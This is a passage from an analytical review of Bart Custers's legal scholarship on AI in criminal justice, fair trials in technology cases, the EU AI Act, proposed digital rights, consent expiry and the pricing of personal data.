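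Online shops often show visitors two versions of a page and keep the one that sells more. Custers argues that fraudsters can do the same with fake bank messages, and that repeated testing makes the messages more and more convincing. He says that all the examples in the chapter are real, but his evidence here is Europol's reports of rising cybercrime, which do not establish how many fraudsters work this way. Another example is a 2019 video address by the president of Gabon, which preceded an attempted coup. Custers calls it a deepfake, but nobody has shown that it was one, so the case is better evidence that the mere suspicion of a deepfake can do damage.

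AI can also help courts choose a sentence. Custers compares a judge to a doctor who picks a treatment based on what worked for similar patients. Dutch probation services already use OxRec, a statistical tool that predicts reoffending. The comparison has a weakness, because judges generally do not assign sentences at random, as medical researchers can with treatments. If judges send the most dangerous offenders to prison, former prisoners will reoffend more often than people who did community service, even if prison works just as well at preventing reoffending. An algorithm trained on these records could therefore make prison look less effective than it is.

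Custers's most detailed example from investigations is Sweetie, a virtual ten-year-old Filipino girl whom the charity Terre des Hommes used to find adults seeking webcam sex with children. He reports that about 20,000 men contacted her and that the project led to convictions in Australia, Belgium and the United Kingdom. The number of men dates from 2013, when human operators typed Sweetie's replies, so it gives little support to the conclusion he draws from it, that the later chatbot version, Sweetie 2.0, can pass for a real child. The legal difficulties he describes apply to both versions. In many countries such an operation may count as entrapment, and some courts could not convict anyone of abuse because no real child was involved.

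In a less controversial use of AI, the Netherlands Forensic Institute's Hansken system indexes text, images and sound from seized phones and computers so that detectives can search them quickly. AI can also estimate whether a suspect's DNA is part of a mixed sample, and help courts compare accounts of a crime by calculating how well the evidence supports each one.

Custers warns that people are bad at judging such probabilities. If a DNA profile matches one in 10,000 people, and any of a city's 200,000 residents could have left the trace, about 20 innocent residents would match in addition to the person who left it. Without other evidence, the chance that a particular matching resident left the trace is therefore about one in 21, or 5%. Someone who concludes that the chance is 99.99% commits the prosecutor's fallacy.

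Custers's main legal criticism is that the law strictly regulates how police and prosecutors collect data but leaves them largely free to analyse lawfully collected data as they like. He argues that rules on analysis would protect victims and witnesses as well as suspects.

### What judges need to understand

In *A fair trial in complex technology cases*, Custers (2024) argues that a trial is not fair if the judge does not understand a technology on which the outcome depends. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives each side a reasonable opportunity to present its case and requires judges to examine the decisive facts themselves. A judge who does not understand a system has to rely on whoever built or operates it, who is usually the stronger party.

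Custers compares three Dutch cases. In 2021, an Amsterdam court ruled on a request by former Uber drivers for access to their data. Uber said its "Driver's Profiles" system contained no profiles of drivers, and the court accepted this without further questions. In April 2023, the Court of Appeal overturned most of the judgment and required Uber to give more detailed reasons for withholding information.

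In the second case, from 2020, the city of Eindhoven had used risk profiles to select addresses for benefit fraud checks. The city could not explain how it had selected them, so the judges could not rule out discrimination and held that it had obtained its evidence unlawfully. Custers thinks that even this ruling falls short of a fair trial, because a court might also reject a lawful system that it has failed to understand. The risk is real, but Eindhoven is not an example of it. The city had to justify its investigation, and the judges did not need to understand the algorithm to see that the city had failed to do so.

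Custers prefers the approach that the Council of State, the highest general administrative court, took in cases about AERIUS. This computer model calculates how much nitrogen farms, traffic and industry deposit in nature reserves. The judges examined the model's data and assumptions in detail, and ruled in 2017 that government agencies must publish such information fully, on time and on their own initiative. In 2019 they held that the government could not use its nitrogen programme as a basis for permits, which halted many building projects. Custers acknowledges that such scrutiny takes time and that few judges have the skills for it.

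Custers goes too far when he concludes from EU case law that judges without expertise must exclude technical evidence. The 2003 judgment he cites concerns evidence on which a party had no real opportunity to comment. The judges' lack of knowledge makes this problem worse but is not enough by itself to exclude the evidence.

His practical proposals are more modest. Law schools could teach some technology, courts could appoint more experts or let them sit as judges, and specialised courts could take the hardest cases. For any of this to work, judges must at least recognise when they need help, much as a family doctor must know when to refer a patient. Three cases cannot show how often judges fail to recognise this. More recently, Custers has also warned of inequality between the parties' lawyers. According to Universiteit Leiden's *What does the popularity of AI mean for the legal field?* (2025),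 he is concerned that large firms can search thousands of cases with AI tools that their opponents may not be able to afford.

The Uber case is also about privacy at work, which Custers and Helena Uršič covered in *Worker Privacy in a Digitalized World under European Law* (2018). Uršič later co-wrote the article on inferred data with him under the name Vrabec. Uber recorded how drivers accelerated and braked, and Custers thinks it reasonable to assume that their profiles affected which rides they got and therefore their earnings. Drivers who cannot see this information can hardly dispute it. The AI Act will add some protection by requiring employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work.

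### The AI Act

According to the European Commission, the AI Act bans a small number of practices, including social scoring and, with some exceptions, emotion recognition at work and in schools. It sets strict conditions for high-risk uses, which include assessing creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and many uses by police and courts. Transparency rules apply to chatbots and deepfakes, and most other systems face no new duties. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models.

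Developers of high-risk systems must check the quality of their data, document how the system works, and make human oversight possible. Anyone who uses such a system for credit assessments must first examine its effects on fundamental rights. For the police, these rules partly fill the gap that Custers criticised in 2022, because they cover the analysis of data as well as its collection. But police forces will register their systems in a part of the EU database that only supervisory authorities can see. The Act bans predictions that a person will commit a crime, but only if they are based "solely" on profiling. Police who combine a profile with other evidence can avoid the ban, although their system may still be high-risk.

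The Act's right to an explanation is broader in this respect. It covers decisions with legal effects that are based on a high-risk system's output, even if a person made the final decision. It could help in the partly automated cases that worried Custers and Heijne. Radtke asks how much this right adds now that the Court has found a right to explanation in the GDPR. The Act's right may be most useful when human involvement keeps a decision outside Article 22.

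The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In April 2026 the Commission still gave that date in its guidance but said that the necessary technical standards were late and that companies needed more time. In its digital omnibus, the Commission proposed delaying the rules, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring.

Custers has written little about the AI Act itself. In 2024 he called its risk-based approach unique in the world and suggested that its specialised supervisory authorities might handle some technical disputes that would otherwise go to court. His most substantial comment, in the article with Häuselmann, concerns the Act's requirement that high-risk systems be accurate enough for their intended purpose. Häuselmann and Custers expect this requirement to cause the same trouble as the GDPR's accuracy rule, because neither law specifies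 how accurate a given system must be.

In the 2025 interview, Custers called AI "a hype" and said that much of what people call AI is fairly traditional data analysis. He did not connect this to the AI Act, but if he is right, some scoring systems may fall outside the Act's definition of AI. The people they assess would then have to rely on the GDPR, which applies whatever technique a company uses.

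## Proposals for new digital rights and for trade in personal data

Most of the GDPR's rights give little help to the woman with the 30% credit score, so Custers has also considered which additional rights people in a digital society would need. In *New digital rights*, Custers (2022) does this through a thought experiment in which legislators could set aside the existing catalogues of fundamental rights and start again.

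### Starting from nothing

Custers distinguishes three types of legal problem that technology can cause. Technology can violate an existing right, as when a risk profile discriminates. It can bring two rights into conflict, such as privacy and security when the police tap a suspect's phone. It can also cause a problem for which no right exists yet. He argues that lawyers have written a great deal about violations and conflicts but little about missing rights, because they usually start from existing law.

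Courts could interpret old rights more broadly to cover new problems. The European Convention on Human Rights dates from 1950, and Custers concedes that its broad wording has helped it last. But he thinks that repeated reinterpretation eventually takes a right too far from its original purpose and makes the law unpredictable. Values may also change. Discrimination law has concentrated on characteristics such as ethnicity and gender, while companies can now set prices by postcode or even by the charge left in a customer's phone. He writes that Uber uses battery charge in this way, but according to the headline of the newspaper article he cites, Uber knows only that customers with dying batteries are more likely to accept higher prices.

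He proposes nine rights:

| Proposed right | What it would offer | Status according to Custers |
|---|---|---|
| To be offline | Freedom from pressure to be always reachable or do everything online | Exists in some countries, such as France, for employees |
| To internet access | A connection that people can afford and use | Exists in some countries, such as Finland |
| Not to know | Protection from unwanted information about oneself | Only in academic literature |
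| To change your mind | A way out of recommendations that follow old interests | Only in academic literature |
| To start over with a clean digital slate | A break with data about one's past | Limited attempt in the GDPR's right to erasure |
| To expiry dates for data | Protection from outdated data | Only in academic literature |
| To know the value of your data | Insight into what a "free" service costs | Only in academic literature |
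| To a clean digital environment | Less data pollution | Extension of an existing right |
| To a safe digital environment | Minimum standards of online safety | Extension of an existing right |

His overview adds a tenth, a right to digital education. Custers stresses that he is offering these rights for debate and does not advocate making each of them law, nor does he claim to have invented them. He proposes no wording for them and leaves open whether they belong in a constitution or in ordinary legislation. That is reasonable for an opening proposal, but it makes the rights hard to assess, since much depends on their exceptions.

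### Predictions, old interests and old mistakes

The right not to know would protect people who do not want to hear certain things about themselves. Custers gives the example of someone who would rather not know her life expectancy but learns it when she applies for life insurance. Knowledge can also put applicants at a disadvantage, because they often have to report a hereditary disease if they know about it. Some predictions may also influence what they predict. For example, a couple who hear that they will probably divorce after five years might call off the wedding.

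Custers writes that no legislation contains a right not to know. This is incorrect for health information, because the Council of Europe's 1997 convention on biomedicine already protects a person's wish not to know. A right that also covers credit scores and other predictions would be new, but it would cause problems. The woman with the 30% score may decline to see it, but she can roughly guess it when a bank refuses her a mortgage, and she can hardly dispute a number she has not seen. Custers acknowledges that the right becomes complicated when organisations use a prediction to make decisions. A right not to be told that a company makes predictions at all would also conflict with the GDPR, which requires companies to tell people about automated decisions.

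Custers suggests that nobody should predict whether a five-year-old is straight or gay, because children should find out for themselves who they are. This example supports banning the prediction rather than just hiding the result from the child, since parents or companies could still use it.

The right to change your mind concerns online recommendations. A football fan who becomes interested in tennis may keep getting football recommendations because the algorithm relies on his old clicks. Suppose a platform recommends sports in proportion to all his past clicks, of which 1,000 were on football. After 50 clicks on tennis, tennis would still make up less than 5% of his recommendations. If the platform counted only his last 100 clicks, tennis would make up half. Much of this right could therefore be achieved by making platforms ignore old clicks. Custers presents no measurements of how long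 real users keep getting outdated recommendations, and a platform that gives more weight to recent clicks would adapt much faster than the one in this example.

He would grant the right only "if not too often". This limit makes more sense in contract law, where repeated changes of mind harm the other party, than in recommendations, where a user who returns to football harms nobody. The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted later in 2022, partly does what he wants by requiring very large platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations without profiling.

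The right to a clean digital slate would go much further than the GDPR's right to erasure. Custers imagines people starting over with a completely new digital identity. He compares them to former prisoners who have served their sentence but cannot find work because of the gap in their CV. His other examples are wild student years and illnesses that people have recovered from. He thinks the right should perhaps be stronger for information about someone's youth, because people learn some things only by trial and error. At a minimum, the law could break the link between a person and particular old data if that person really needs it.

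The EU has since adopted a narrow rule of this kind. Under the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, insurers may not use a cancer diagnosis for a policy linked to a consumer loan once a set period has passed since treatment. Each member state sets that period, up to a maximum of 15 years. The rule is workable because it specifies the data, the use and the time limit. A general right would also have to deal with cases where others have good reason to know about someone's past, such as a school hiring a teacher.

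A clean slate also would not solve the problem Custers uses to introduce it, the feedback loop in police records. A resident of a heavily patrolled neighbourhood could have her record wiped, but the police could still apply the neighbourhood's profile to her.

### Consent with an expiry date

Custers suggests that personal data could carry an expiry date, as milk and bread do. A record of someone's hobby might count as correct for three or five years, and after that as incorrect unless that person confirms it. Nobody knows when a person will move house, but a date of origin would at least let a company see that an address from 1985 may be wrong.

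He would also make consent expire, an idea he had raised with colleagues in 2013 and developed in *Click here to consent forever* (2016). Companies usually ask for consent at registration and rarely ask again. With a three-year limit, someone who joins a social network in December 2026 would consent until December 2029. If she then ignored the request to renew, the company would have to stop using her data unless it had another legal ground.

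Such a limit would deal with forgotten accounts and let people reconsider when a company's practices have changed. Medical researchers face a similar problem with biobanks, which store tissue samples for studies not yet designed. Ploug (2020) describes an "expiry problem" with broad consent, because research methods, purposes and types of data change. In *Reconsidering Open-Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research*, Rothstein (2025) argues that one-time consent is also inadequate because participants' health and values may change.

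The obvious objection is that if people get more consent requests, they will agree to more of them without reading. The Centre for Internet and Society's *A Critique of Consent in Information Privacy* lists failure to read privacy notices as an old problem that big data has made worse, and Custers and colleagues had found it common among social media users. Someone with 90 accounts and a three-year limit on consent would get 30 renewal requests a year, and would probably pay them no more attention than the original requests.

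But an expiry date can work even if nobody reads anything, as long as consent lapses when people don't respond. It would therefore help most with services people have abandoned and least with those they use every day, where they will click "agree" to get back in. Ploug defends a national platform for managing biobank consent against the objection that renewal costs too much and burdens participants. A platform for thousands of companies would be much harder to organise. Expiry would also change the data, because people who renew may differ from those who do not, and a model trained only on data from those who renew may work less well for everyone else.

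### What personal data are worth

Users of free online services usually give their data in exchange, and few know what it is worth. In *Pricing Privacy* (2018), Gianclaudio Malgieri, then a doctoral researcher in Brussels, and Custers propose requiring companies to tell them. The duty would be added to Articles 13 and 14 GDPR, which already list what a controller must tell people, and would apply whenever the value of the data matters to the transaction.

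Malgieri and Custers try to show that a price for personal data can be calculated, though they do not choose a single one. According to press figures from 2013, data brokers charged 0.05 cents for a person's age, gender and location, 0.21 cents for the details of someone shopping for a car, 11 cents for those of a pregnant woman and 26 cents for data on certain health conditions. All the data on one person usually comes to less than a dollar, although a broker can sell the same data many times.

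Advertising gives a higher figure. At 50 cents to a dollar per 1,000 personalised advertisements on Facebook, a user who sees 20 a day brings in 30 to 60 cents a month. Malgieri and Custers also divide Facebook's 2015 revenue of $17.93 billion by its 1.59 billion users, which gives about $11 a year, or 94 cents a month. They find the similar results reassuring. But both calculations measure what Facebook earns from a user, including some advertising revenue it would earn without her data.

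A better measure is how much more advertisers pay when an advertisement uses personal data. The think tank Bruegel (2026) cites research by Wernerfelt and colleagues, who found that advertisements on Meta's platforms sell for more when Meta targets them with data from outside its own services. Malgieri and Custers report that companies can charge roughly ten times as much for personalised advertising as for standard advertising. At that ratio, personal data would account for 27 to 54 of the 30 to 60 cents.

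The evidence that showing users a price for their data would help them is weak. Malgieri and Custers write that research has shown that awareness increases strongly when people see what their data are worth, but the studies they cite are about energy-efficiency labels and carbon dioxide labels for cars. A price could also have the opposite effect, because a user who learns that her data bring in 94 cents a month may decide that they are not worth protecting, although a leak could cost her far more.

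The company would also have a reason to quote a low price, since it is in effect the buyer. Malgieri and Custers therefore want data protection authorities to publish pricing guidelines and check whether companies follow them. They concede that rich people may get better offers, because their data are generally worth more to companies. They also concede that data protection law alone cannot solve this problem.

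### Whether people can pay with their data

If data have a price, a company could let users choose between providing data and paying money. Malgieri and Custers rejected this model as incompatible with the GDPR, because people must be able to refuse or withdraw consent without suffering a disadvantage. The EU's Court of Justice has since been less strict. In *Meta Platforms* (C-252/21, July 2023), it held that users who refuse consent must get an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". Europe's data protection authorities added in 2024 that large platforms will usually not comply if they offer only a choice between paying and consenting to personalised advertising.

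Four years after their pricing proposal, Custers and Malgieri (2022) argued in *Priceless data* that people cannot pay with personal data because EU law does not recognise ownership of such data. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data, and nobody can give away a fundamental right. At most, a user can permit a company to process her data, and she can withdraw her consent at any time.

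Custers and Malgieri compare this to a customer who buys a car and takes back the payment a month later without returning the car. They admit that an online service is more like a newspaper subscription, which ends when the reader stops paying. This comparison is also imperfect, because a user can have some of her data erased and keep using the service. Companies that rely on a contract or on their legitimate interests face similar problems. This creates legal uncertainty for companies and a contradiction in EU policy, which protects personal data as a fundamental right while trying to build an economy on them.

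The proposals in the two articles are compatible. Custers and Malgieri write that their plan to inform people about the value of their data did not endorse trade in those data, and a company can report what it earns from data without owning them. The reasoning is harder to reconcile. In 2018 they wrote that personal data "can be commodified, but personal data rights will still be intact", whereas in 2022 they gave those same intact rights as their reason for saying that EU law disqualifies personal data as a commodity.

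The earlier view is more convincing on this point. An employee cannot sign away her right to resign, yet employers still pay for labour. An inalienable right makes an exchange less secure but not impossible, and Custers and Malgieri themselves observe that people rarely withdraw consent. Bruegel has a simpler objection to the word "trading": the seller usually still has the data afterwards.

A price tag may still encourage people to think of privacy as something to sell. According to a post by the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, giving consumers control and sharing the wealth from their data are both worthy aims, but the law should pursue them separately because a commercial approach to privacy will ultimately undermine it. Companies could avoid some of this risk by reporting what they earn from a user instead of a price. For example, "We earned $11 from advertising to you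 last year" doesn't suggest that the user's privacy is for sale at that amount.

### Reusing data

Much of the value of data comes from using them more than once. In *Big data and data reuse*, Custers and Uršič (2016) classify forms of reuse, including recycling, repurposing and recontextualising. An example from *Pricing Privacy* illustrates the differences. In 2015 the American life insurer John Hancock began offering customers a discount of up to 15% if they let a Fitbit track their activity. An insurer recycles the step counts if it uses them again to calculate next year's discount, and repurposes them if it uses them to advertise running shoes. A bank that obtains them to assess a loan application recontextualises them, and a low count may then reflect a broken leg and be unrelated to the customer's finances. The customer may also want to reuse the data herself, for instance by sharing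 them with researchers or taking them to another insurer.

Custers and Bachlechner say in *Advancing the EU Data Economy* (2017) that organisations reuse data much less than they could. They set four conditions for reuse, which must be legal, technically possible, acceptable to the public and valuable enough to support a business. The bank might meet the technical and commercial conditions but fail the legal and public ones if customers had agreed to share their step counts only for a discount on insurance.

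Custers also worked on e-SIDES, an EU project on the ethical and societal implications of data science. With Karolina La Fors and Esther Keymolen, he published *Reassessing values for emerging big data technologies* (2019), which combines approaches that build values into a technology's design with approaches that start from its applications. He cites it in *New digital rights* to support the point that existing law may not cover some of the values at stake.

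### New rights or better use of old ones

Kettemann and Böck (2024) disagree that such gaps call for new rights. In *The Rights We Have Are Always On*, they call demands for new human rights "misguided". They argue that existing rights apply both online and offline, and that courts and governments should interpret them for new technology and apply them to companies as well as states. Instead of calling for a right to "digital dignity", for example, they would have platforms bring their terms of service into line with human rights. They also worry that calls for new rights undermine states' existing commitments.

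This position is closer to Custers's than it sounds. Kettemann and Böck call internet access a fundamental right, and it is one of the nine rights he proposes. They may derive it from older rights such as freedom of expression, but Custers also describes several of his proposals as extensions of existing rights. He also agrees that the old catalogues of rights remain as relevant as ever.

In *Rights in the Digital Age*, a report for the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, Müller (2025) further supports the case for new rights. She argues that countries should protect digital rights in their constitutions, because constitutional provisions take precedence over ordinary laws and are harder to amend. Most of her recommendations concern applying and adapting existing rights, including against technology companies, but she also discusses newer ones, such as the rights to disconnect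 and to cybersecurity.

The durability of fundamental rights suits broad principles, such as online safety or internet access, better than expiry dates, because legislators may have to change a three-year limit if users receive too many renewal requests. A judge can hardly derive such a limit from a general right to privacy, so interpretation alone does not help much either. Ordinary legislation suits most of Custers's more original proposals better. The EU's rules on cancer diagnoses and on recommendations without profiling each deal with part of a problem he identified, and neither required a new fundamental right.
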